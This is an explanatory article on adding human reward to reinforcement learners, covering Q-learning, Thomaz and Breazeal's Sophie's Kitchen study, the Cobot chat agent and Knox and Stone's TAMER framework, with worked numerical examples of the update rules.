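# Adding human reward to a reinforcement learner's reward: the methods of Thomaz and Breazeal and of Knox and Stone, and what they cannot prevent

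## How a reinforcement learner acts and where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated room or the surroundings of a physical robot. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been correct. The designer only writes the rule that turns events into numbers, and these numbers are called the task reward.

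Learning this way can take thousands of attempts, and some may do damage. Both problems are reasons to have a person guide the learner. Someone who watches the agent can send it positive or negative signals, called human reward. In 2006 Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal published work in which people sent approval and disapproval to an agent in a simulated kitchen, Sophie's Kitchen, and the agent added these signals to its task reward. Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* describes a framework called TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict a trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. How much human reward can do depends a good deal on when it reaches the agent.

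### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, written γ. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

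*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), gives the example of a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can. It collects more cans by searching than by waiting, but searching drains the battery, and a low battery may run out. If that happens, someone has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3 and starts again with the battery high.

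A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of choosing each action. A good policy is one that earns a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a can picked up on the next step adds 1 to the return, and a can picked up on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ at 0, the robot would consider only the next reward, while with γ close to 1 it would make a long unrewarded trip to the charger so that it could collect more cans afterwards.

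To choose well, the agent needs to estimate the return that each action leads to. This estimate is the Q-value, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. The can-collecting robot needs only five Q-values, two for when its battery is high and three for when it is low.

### The Q-learning update

The agent starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them as it goes. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the correction after each action is

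Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state it ended up in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward received and the discounted value of continuing from s′ as well as the agent knows how. Subtracting the old Q(s, a) gives the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

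The following example of the update rule uses invented numbers. Suppose the robot's battery is low and its Q-values in that state are 4 for searching and 3.9 for recharging. It searches and the battery dies. The reward is −3, and after the rescue the robot is back in the high state, where its best Q-value is 5. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate for searching is −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, which is 2.5 below the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the Q-value for searching falls by 0.25, to 3.75. Recharging now ranks first, so the robot will normally recharge the next time its battery runs low, but it learned this only after the battery had died and it had to be rescued.

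Knox and Stone combined their model of the trainer with SARSA(λ). Where Q-learning uses the maximum Q-value in the next state, SARSA(λ) uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually chooses next. It also applies each correction to earlier actions, multiplying it by γλ for each step back. With γ and λ both at 0.9, an action ten steps back still gets about 12 percent of the correction.

### The order of events, and exploration

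One turn of the agent's cycle runs in a fixed order:

1. The agent observes the state.
2. It chooses an action.
3. The action goes to the environment, which carries it out.
4. The reward comes back, together with the new state.
5. The agent updates its Q-values.

SARSA makes its next choice just before the update, because the update needs to know it. Nothing else in the order changes.

At the second step the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that doesn't have the highest Q-value. Its early Q-values are mostly wrong, and if it always took the action with the highest one, it might never try an action it had underestimated and so never correct the estimate. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani,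 2021) also describes the softmax rule, which gives every action some chance of being chosen and a larger chance to actions with higher Q-values.

Exploration can reduce the reward an agent collects while it learns, as Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows. An agent has to cross a grid from start to goal, with a cliff along the lower edge. Each ordinary step earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, but the agent occasionally falls off because some of its steps are random. SARSA's updates include these exploratory missteps, so it learns a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward during training. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up on the shortest route.

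The Q-learning agent in this example has an adequate estimate of how bad the cliff is, because it has received the penalty of 100 many times. It still falls because its choice rule sometimes picks an action at random, regardless of the estimate, and a larger penalty would not change the random part of that rule. Exploration is also hard to remove, because the proof that Q-learning reaches the optimal values assumes that the agent keeps updating every action in every state, including the bad ones.

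### Why learning from task reward is slow

In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that it is nearly always zero. An agent in a maze may get a reward of 1 for finding the exit and nothing before that, so until it finds the exit by chance, it has no reason to prefer one turn to another. Sutton and Barto note that Marvin Minsky called this aimless wandering the "plateau problem" in 1961.

Reaching the goal once is not enough to learn the route, because the reward is also delayed. It arrives after the last step but may depend on decisions made much earlier. Minsky named this difficulty too. He called it the credit-assignment problem, because credit for a success has to be divided among the many choices that led to it. Suppose an agent starts with all its Q-values at zero and wanders through a grid whose only reward is at the goal. When it first reaches the goal, a method that updates one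 step at a time raises only the Q-value of the final move. On the next successful trip, the move before that can gain a little, because it now leads to a state with some value. Value spreads back roughly one step per trip, so a route of fifty steps needs about fifty successes before the first move's Q-value rises. SARSA(λ) speeds this up by giving every move on the path a share of the credit straight away, though the earliest moves get very little.

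Tetris shows how long learning from task reward can take. Knox and Stone collected published results for programs that learned the game this way. One, which used a method called policy iteration, learned nothing in its first 100 games but cleared 3,183 lines per game by game 1,500. Another, which combined reinforcement learning with a search method, also showed no learning until game 100 and reached 348,895 lines per game after 5,000 games. Both became strong players, but a person watching the first 100 games would have seen no progress.

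A designer can try to fill the gap by rewarding intermediate achievements. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and still lose the game. A watching person is a more flexible source of intermediate reward than a rule written in advance. Someone who understands the task can see that a move was good long before the task reward confirms it, and can respond within a second or two. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer even removes the credit-assignment problem, because the trainer weighs the long-term effects before pressing the button. That is plausible for Tetris, where pieces fall slowly and most people can recognize a bad placement. Judging long-term effects is harder in tasks where the consequences take longer to show.

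### Three places where a person can enter

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) works out where a person can step in by treating the agent as a black box, a function that takes in a state and a reward and puts out an action. The person acts through a "protocol program" that sits between the agent and the environment. Only the state, the reward and the action pass through this program, so those are the only things the person can change, separately or in combination.

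A person can change what the agent observes before it chooses an action. The program might hide confusing details of the state, or feed the agent a simulation until the person judges it ready for the real environment. The agent still makes the choice, so making the can-collecting robot's battery read "low" a little early would make a flat battery less likely but would not rule it out.

A person can change which action reaches the environment. When the robot chooses to search, the program holds the command while the person checks it, and doesn't send it if the person objects. Abel and colleagues call this action pruning when it removes particular actions from particular states.

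A person can also change the reward. After each action, the program receives the new state and the reward, and passes the reward to the person, who returns a number to replace it. The agent uses that number to update its Q-values, then chooses its next action. Suppose the robot searches on a low battery and finds a can without running out of power. A disapproving onlooker might add −2 to the reward of 1, so the agent learns from a reward of −1. The agent receives only the total, so it cannot separate the person's contribution from the original reward.

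Because the scheme treats the agent as a sealed box, it works with any learning algorithm. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes methods that depend on knowing how the agent learns. Najar and Chetouani's survey, which considers the agent's internal workings, notes that human advice can also act on the agent's value estimates, its policy, or the rule by which it selects an action. A change to the selection rule takes effect before the agent acts, so a human signal that arrives after one action can, once the agent has stored it in a suitable form, directly influence the choice of a later one. Najar and Chetouani also distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones.

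### Two meanings of "shaping"

Writers on human reward often call it "shaping", a word with two easily confused meanings. In the older sense, which comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, shaping means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants, so what earns a reward changes as the learner improves. Skinner and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they rewarded anything that resembled one, at first merely looking at the ball, and raised the standard as the pigeon improved. Within minutes it was sending the ball off the walls of the box.

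In much of the reinforcement learning literature, shaping has the narrower meaning of adding a term to the reward function. The task reward stays the same, and the agent learns from the sum. The added term may be a fixed formula, unlike Skinner's standard, which rises. Knox and Stone note the difference and use the word as animal trainers do, for training an agent through positive and negative signals; a TAMER agent needs no task reward. Najar and Chetouani use it more broadly still, for any way of bringing advice into the learning process. The phrase "reward shaping" is less ambiguous and has the first of these meanings. Thomaz and Breazeal's method is reward shaping in this sense, with a person rather than a formula supplying the added reward.

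A person who adds to an agent's reward cannot prevent the action they are judging, because the environment has already carried it out by the time the signal counts. Skinner, likewise, could withhold food only after the pigeon had done the wrong thing. This hardly matters for a clumsy move in Tetris, because the agent will make thousands more moves and the next ones may be better. It matters a great deal for an action that nobody would accept even once.

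## Adding a person's reward to the task's reward: Thomaz and Breazeal

People had controlled a learning agent's reward before Thomaz and Breazeal's work. In 2000 a software agent called Cobot began learning from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online community where people chat, move between rooms and act out gestures by typing verbs. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game known as a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" to send it a positive or negative number. A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) note in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that users had been directing such verbs at Cobot long before it could learn from them.

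Cobot had no task reward, so it learned about its nine actions only from people. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that 254 users sent 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months, about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot kept a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Its policy for User M came to choose a roll call 99 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for random choice.

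Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues think that some users grew bored with actions they had liked at first, and that satisfied users stopped sending feedback. User M, for example, sent less as Cobot's behaviour came to match what User M wanted. Cobot also credited some rewards to the wrong action. An older part of the program, which did not learn, answered people who spoke to it, and users sometimes rewarded one of those answers. Cobot then credited the reward to whichever of the nine actions it had taken last.

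### The cake task

Thomaz and Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab built a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen, to study how people use a reward signal. In the game, an animated robot called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake. It stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and works with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. At each step Sophie can turn left or right to the next location, pick up an object there, put down the object it is holding, or use that object on another one. It can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven.

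A state in this game consists of Sophie's location, the location of every object, and the contents of the bowl and the tray. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, puts the number of states at around 10,000, with between 2 and 7 actions available in each. Successful sequences are long because Sophie has to fetch the objects from the shelf one by one. Thomaz's doctoral thesis built around the game, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), gives an example that takes 28 actions.

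The game supplies its own task reward. Finishing the cake earns a positive reward, and every state before that earns −0.04, which encourages short sequences of actions. Some mistakes are "disasters", such as putting the eggs in the oven. A disaster earns −1, ends the attempt and puts Sophie and all the objects back at the shelf.

This task reward gives Sophie very little guidance early in the recipe. The discount factor is 0.75, which is low for such a long task. If the finished cake earned a reward of 1, that reward would be worth 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, at the first of the 28 steps, which is a hundredth of the penalty for a single step.

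The player's messages can be much larger. Clicking on the kitchen and dragging the mouse upwards draws a green bar, and dragging downwards draws a red one. The length of the bar sets the human reward, anywhere from −1 to +1, and releasing the button sends it. A full green bar would offset the per-step penalty for 25 actions, nearly the whole recipe, and a full red one equals the penalty for a disaster. Sophie keeps acting while the player draws the bar, and if two messages arrive within one step, only the later one counts.

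### Algorithm 1, line by line

Sophie learns by standard Q-learning. Thomaz's thesis sets the procedure out in seven lines, under the name Algorithm 1:

1. Name the variables: s is the last state, s′ the current state, a the last action and r the reward.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 6 for as long as the agent is learning.
3. Choose an action a at random, giving actions with higher Q-values a better chance.
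4. Carry out a, which leads to the new state s′. Pause briefly, so that the player has time to send a reward.
5. Read the reward r.
6. Update Q(s, a) by the Q-learning rule, with the learning rate α at 0.3 and the discount factor γ at 0.75.
7. End the loop.

Apart from the pause, this is the standard Q-learning cycle. The agent receives human reward and task reward as a single number, r, in line 5. Thomaz and colleagues describe line 3 slightly differently, as a random choice among the actions whose Q-values are within a set margin of the highest. In both descriptions, the choice depends only on Q-values the agent has already stored.

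The player's message enters at line 5, after line 4 has carried out the action. Suppose Sophie is at the table holding the eggs, all the Q-values are still zero, and line 3 selects a turn to the right, towards the oven. The player expects trouble and sends a full red message. With the step cost, r is −1.04, and line 6 lowers the Q-value of turning right, in the state Sophie has just left, from 0 to −0.312. The loop then returns to line 3. Sophie is now at the oven with the eggs in hand and has three possible actions: turn left, turn right or put the eggs down, which is the disaster. The red message has changed none of their Q-values, so the chance of disaster is one in three, the same as if the player had sent nothing.

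The message does make Sophie less likely to turn to the oven the next time it holds the eggs at the table, but only if everything else in the kitchen is the same. If the flour is in the bowl now but wasn't before, Sophie is in a different state, which has its own Q-values. Thomaz and Breazeal point out in their article *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, which has the same title as the thesis, that a reward changes the agent's choices only when the agent returns to the state where it took the action, which can take a very long time.

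### The study with 18 players

For the first study, the researchers recruited 18 people from the campus by email. The players' ratings of their experience with machine learning varied widely and averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, which Thomaz and colleagues consider above average. The written instructions listed the steps for baking a cake and explained that players could not tell Sophie what to do, only send feedback.

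Players could also click on an object to attach a message to it, or click anywhere else to send a message about the situation in general. The researchers included this option to learn what people meant by their messages. The game recorded which kind each message was, but the learning algorithm treated both kinds as rewards for the last state and action.

Each player trained Sophie until satisfied, and Sophie then had to bake the cake alone as a test. Players earned $5 to $10, depending on how far Sophie got. All but one of the players taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only the 13 people who completed the full task.

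A success rate of 17 out of 18 is good evidence that people with no special training can teach a Q-learning agent through this interface. The study doesn't show whether they taught it faster than it would have learned by itself, because it had no group in which Sophie learned from task reward alone. Such a group would probably have done badly, given the low discount factor and the long recipe, though nobody measured this. *Sophie's Kitchen*, a short summary of the project from the MIT Media Lab, reports that the players' strategies greatly influenced how long the teaching took, but all of those players were sending rewards. Thomaz's follow-up experiments, which tested a guidance channel and an undo response, had comparison groups, but people sent human reward in those groups too.

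Algorithm 1 treats a reward as feedback on what the agent has just done. Thomaz and colleagues designed the study to find out whether people would use rewards that way.

### Rewards for actions that had not happened yet

Many players did not use object rewards as feedback. An object reward given as feedback should concern the object Sophie used last, but for 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of their object rewards did. In interviews, many players said they had clicked on the object they wanted Sophie to use next, or on one they wanted it to leave alone. Some added that this "didn't seem to work". Others said they had never understood what an object reward meant to the agent.

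The researchers also looked at positive rewards given to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it, because such a reward could only be a hint to pick the object up. A reward for flour on the shelf might be praise for tidying up, since some players had Sophie put things away after use, but no sensible sequence of actions puts an empty bowl or tray back on the shelf. Fifteen of the 18 players sent at least one of these hints, which Thomaz calls anticipatory rewards, and for well over half of the players they made up a substantial share of all their rewards to the bowl and tray.

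Algorithm 1 cannot use a hint of this kind. Suppose Sophie turns from the table back to the shelf with empty hands. The player clicks on the empty bowl and sends +1, meaning "pick that up". The reward goes to the turn because it was the last action. If the Q-values of the turn and of every action at the shelf were 0, the turn's Q-value rises to 0.3 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.288. The Q-value of picking up the bowl stays at 0, the same as for picking up the spoon.

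Later updates will not pass the credit on to the action the player had in mind either, because Q-learning only carries value backwards. A reward for picking up the bowl would, in time, raise the value of turning to the shelf, because the turn makes the pick-up possible, but a reward for the turn does not raise the value of the pick-up. Sophie learns from the hint to go to the shelf, and if the player repeats the hint whenever Sophie faces the shelf, it may learn to keep turning back there.

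A player who responds slowly can do more damage. If the player is still dragging the mouse when Sophie makes its next choice, and Sophie picks up the spoon, the message arrives after that action. Sophie then gets the 0.288 for picking up the spoon, so the player has rewarded it for ignoring the hint. Sophie's players had a brief pause in which to respond, while Cobot's users had minutes before the program took another of its nine actions.

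The option to click on objects may have encouraged such hints. The instructions explained it with the words "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", and pointing at a thing is a natural way to ask someone to fetch it. But the study could detect hints only when players attached them to objects. A player who sent a general green message as Sophie turned towards the shelf might have meant "well done" or "go on", and the logs would look the same. The figure of 15 out of 18 is a fair measure of how many people will try to steer an agent through its reward, even after reading that they can't, but it doesn't show how much of the total reward was steering.

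Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving players a separate way to send guidance. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* instead describes a version of TAMER, tested on a humanoid robot called Nexi, that takes feedback on actions the robot intends as well as on those it has carried out. People already scold children and dogs who look about to do something wrong. A robot that can learn from such a warning can learn to avoid an accident without first causing one. In Algorithm 1, the same warning counts against whatever the agent did last.

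### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8 percent of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of their session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement does not fully explain the imbalance.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie like a human pupil who needs encouragement, and several told the interviewers they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, they may have given up on negative messages because these seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to any reward. Players can easily overlook this after praise, but after a red message they expect Sophie to stop or turn back, and when it carries on, it seems to be ignoring them. The study cannot separate these explanations, and both could be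 true. The second fits the eggs example, where a red message sent in good time leaves the next choice unchanged.

The imbalance matters because Q-learning uses each reward's numerical value, whatever the player meant by it. If a player sends +0.5 to encourage Sophie, line 6 counts it as a reward for the last action, large enough to outweigh the penalty for twelve steps. Even if that action was useless, the reward encourages Sophie to repeat it. Too much praise can even make cycling through rewarded steps more rewarding than finishing the cake.

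### Players who changed their approach

Players sent rewards at an increasing rate through the first three quarters of the session, although Cobot had led the researchers to expect a decline. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many players were sending close to one per action or more. Only the latest message in each step counts, so players who sent more than one per action wasted some.

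The interviews suggest why the rate rose. Players said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie did not react to it. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. Q-learning does look this way from outside. The agent explores more or less at random while its Q-values change unseen, and the player sees the benefit only when a disaster sends Sophie back to the start and it passes through the same states again. Players also correctly concluded that object rewards had no special effect. Many tried them early and had largely stopped using them by the last quarter.

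Cobot's users and Sophie's players may be less different than these trends suggest. Sophie's players had a session of about half an hour, with a test at the end and money that depended on the result, while Cobot's users were passing the time in a chat room over several months. The published trend for Sophie also omits the last quarter of training, when a player whose agent was already competent would have had most reason to give less feedback.

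In both cases, the rewards people sent depended not only on the agent's state and action but also on what they believed about the agent and how well it had been doing lately. A Markov decision process, by contrast, has a fixed reward function, so the same action with the same result has the same expected reward throughout training. Thomaz and colleagues observe that players also gave more reward later in training, while Q-learning benefits more from rewards early on.

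Line 6 causes a further problem when the trainer stops sending rewards. Suppose a player rewards Sophie once with +1 for picking up the bowl, raising the Q-value of that action from 0 to 0.288. The next time Sophie does it, the player thinks the lesson is over and sends nothing. The algorithm treats this silence as a reward of −0.04 rather than as missing feedback, and if the following state has no value yet, the Q-value drops to 0.19. After another silent visit it is 0.12. Unless the value of the finished cake has propagated back to that step by then, Sophie gradually unlearns what the player taught it.

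## Learning a model of the trainer's approval: Knox and Stone

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed the TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) at the University of Texas at Austin. A TAMER agent ignores task reward and chooses its actions by how much approval it predicts for them. It skips its update whenever the trainer sends nothing, so silence does not undo what it has learned. Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because the agent is already good enough.

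### What the trainer's signal means

TAMER relies on the trainer to weigh an action's long-term effects before responding to it. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces now but will lead to trouble later. A trainer who foresees the trouble will punish the move immediately, so the signal already includes the trainer's judgement of the move's later effects.

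If trainers judge this way, human reward resembles a Q-value more than a task reward, so the agent can learn from each signal directly, without passing value back step by step from the end of the task. The signal is noisy, however, and slightly late, because the trainer needs a moment to judge the action and press a button.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human reward as rich but flawed, and task reward as poor but flawless. Human reward is rich because each signal separates good behaviour from bad, and flawed because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Task reward is flawless only by definition, because it determines which policies count as best. The designer may still have written a rule that rewards the wrong thing.

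TAMER can tolerate some of these flaws because the agent needs only the trainer's ranking of the actions in each state. A trainer who praises nearly everything, as many of Sophie's players did, can still teach the right behaviour by praising the better actions more.

Standards that change during training are a bigger problem. People's approval of an action depends on how well the agent has been behaving, whereas the action's Q-value under the best policy does not. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in its first two attempts, depending on the group. In the third attempt, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route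 at 9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards, so they recommend learning methods that give recent signals more weight. This helps the agent adapt when a trainer's standards change, but it can also make the agent forget what it has learned. Suppose a trainer praises a correct action with +1 at first, but with only +0.2 once it has become routine. The rating the agent predicts for that action falls towards +0.2, and the agent may come to prefer a worse action that last earned +0.5. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER can unlearn behaviour in this way when trainers taper their praise. A newer method, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), allows for changing standards by converting scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour that the trainer judged close together in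 time.

### The TAMER loop

Knox and Stone call the agent's prediction Ĥ, pronounced "H-hat". Ĥ(s, a) is the human reward that the agent expects for taking action a in state s. When actions are slow enough for the trainer to judge them one by one, the agent repeats these steps:

1. Add up the signals that the trainer has sent since the last time step. Call the total h.
2. If h is 0, go straight to step 4.
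3. Compare h with the prediction for the last action, and move the prediction towards h.
4. Observe the current state.
5. Calculate Ĥ for every available action and choose the action with the highest value.
6. Carry out the action and wait for the next time step.

Step 3 is an ordinary regression problem, in which the agent fits a function to examples. Each example is an action in a state, and the trainer's signal is its label. If the agent kept a separate number for each action in each state, the update would be

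Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

where α is again the learning rate. Knox and Stone instead used models that generalize from one state to another. Their Tetris agent, which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, describe in detail, summarizes the board in 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. It represents a placement by the change it makes to these numbers, and Ĥ is a weighted sum of the changes. If the trainer punishes a placement that opens a hole, the weight for new holes goes down, and so does the prediction for placements that open holes on any other board. Sophie's Q-values had no such connection, so a lesson in one of its 10,000 or so states stayed there.

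The agent normally takes no random actions, so the trainer directs its exploration. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the approval the agent predicts for it eventually drops below what it predicts for another action, and the agent switches to that one. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in Tetris and mountain car, a simulated driving task, but they note that the agent needs some other way of exploring when the trainer doesn't know about some actions or cannot judge them.

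### Dividing a late signal among recent actions

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, which leaves the trainer time to judge each placement. In mountain car, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it takes several actions before the trainer can press a key. It then has to estimate which action the trainer was judging.

Knox and Stone start from a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the trainer's response to it. If a time step began u seconds before the key press and ended v seconds before it, its share of the credit is

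c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = v to x = u

Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, so the shares add up to 1. For the density, Knox and colleagues propose a gamma distribution, a curve with a single peak and a long tail of slow responses. It roughly fits the psychologist William Hockley's measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button. For mountain car, Knox and Stone used a simpler density that is uniform from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Actions less than 0.2 seconds old get no credit because they assumed nobody can respond that fast.

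The following example uses this uniform density with invented predictions. The trainer presses the approval key, worth +1, exactly at the end of a 0.15-second time step. The learning rate is 0.1, and for simplicity the agent stores a separate prediction for each step's state and action.

| Time step, in seconds before the press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit | Ĥ before | Ĥ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
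| 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0 | 0.03 |

Each credit is the overlap divided by 0.4, the width of the density. The agent calculates the reward it expected by weighting its prediction for each step by that step's credit: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2. The trainer sent 1, so the error is 0.8. Each prediction then changes by the learning rate times the error times the step's credit, which is 0.02 for the second row and 0.03 for the third and fourth.

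If the trainer meant only one of these actions, the others were credited by mistake. Knox and Stone think the effect is probably small, because all the candidate actions are recent. The formula also assigns credit only to past actions, so it would treat the hints that Sophie's players gave about future actions as feedback on past ones. The trainers' instructions, reproduced in Knox and Stone's web supplement to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tell them not to give feedback on an action they expect but have not yet seen.

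### Tetris: quick to learn, far from the best

Nine people, five with a background in AI and four with no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. They pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove, and repeated presses made the signal stronger. Each person practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone report the results of the third.

By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone's attempts with SARSA(λ) had reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. A program by Ramon and Driessens, which learned from task reward, needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines.

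The comparison has some weaknesses. The figures for most of the other programs come from earlier publications, and the count of three games leaves out the trainers' practice. An earlier version of Ramon and Driessens's program also cleared about 42 lines in its third game, though its designers rejected it because it had unlearned its skill by the fifth. But most of the published programs showed no improvement in their first 100 games, so the advantage in early learning is too large to be explained by these weaknesses.

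The agents improved little after the third game, and most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth because they thought the agent could not get any better. Much better play was possible in Tetris. A genetic algorithm, which learned nothing in its first 500 games, eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, nearly 9,000 times as many as the TAMER agents.

Knox and Stone suspect that the learning method caused the plateau. Other programs had played far better using the same kind of weighted sum, but such a sum may be too simple to predict a person's approval even if it can represent a good way of playing. Updates with a fixed learning rate had also worked badly in Tetris. The study did not test these explanations. The plateau could also have come from trainers who were satisfied too early, since Ĥ stops changing when they stop pressing keys.

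### Mountain car: a smaller advantage

In mountain car, a simulated car starts between two hills and must reach the top of one of them. It has to drive back and forth first to gain momentum, so accelerating away from the goal is sometimes the right action. This makes the task a good test of whether trainers look ahead, although trainers from the AI field had some help. As instructed, they first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest strategy.

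Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, where an episode is one trip to the goal. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. They measured performance by the task reward, −1 per time step, which the human-trained agents never used. For comparison they ran two SARSA(λ) agents, one tuned to collect as much reward as possible over 3 episodes and the other over 20.

The TAMER agents did better on average than the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally. Over all 20 episodes, the TAMER agents collected more task reward than either. The SARSA(λ) agents were a strong baseline because Knox and Stone had tuned them through at least fifty rounds of trial runs, which are not counted in the 20 episodes.

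Performance depended considerably on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both SARSA(λ) agents, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode SARSA(λ) agent. Technical knowledge seems to have mattered little. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, but four people are too few to be sure.

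Knox and Stone conclude from both tasks that TAMER agents start well ahead but that many agents learning from task reward later pass them. A TAMER agent learns only from its trainer's feedback, so it cannot use the task reward to correct its trainer or discover a faster route. Knox and Stone therefore later combined Ĥ with task reward in methods called TAMER+RL.

### A robot with a separate stop button

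*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes the use of TAMER on the robot Nexi. Knox taught it five behaviours, such as approaching an object or stopping at conversational distance from it, by changing only his feedback and the way he moved the object. Each took 4.7 to 27.3 minutes of active training. He was the only trainer, so the study shows that the method can work on a physical robot but not how well other people could use it. Most failed sessions came from a mismatch between what he saw and what the robot detected. For instance, when the object left the range of the tracking cameras, the robot went on acting on its last known position, so his feedback applied to the wrong state. The remote control had buttons for reward and punishment, and a separate one that ended training and made the robot stand still, to prevent collisions.

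### How TAMER differs from reward shaping

Knox and Stone's supplement includes instructions for turning SARSA(λ) into TAMER, and these show exactly where it departs from Thomaz and Breazeal's method. The designer replaces the task reward with the human signal, sets both γ and λ to 0, removes random exploration, and skips the update when there is no signal. With one stored value for each action in each state, the two updates look like this:

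Adding human reward in Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

TAMER: Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

The second line does not include the task reward r, so TAMER adds nothing to that reward and is not reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as reward replacement. The line also has no term for future value. With the discount factor at 0, the agent looks for the action that the trainer would approve of most right now.

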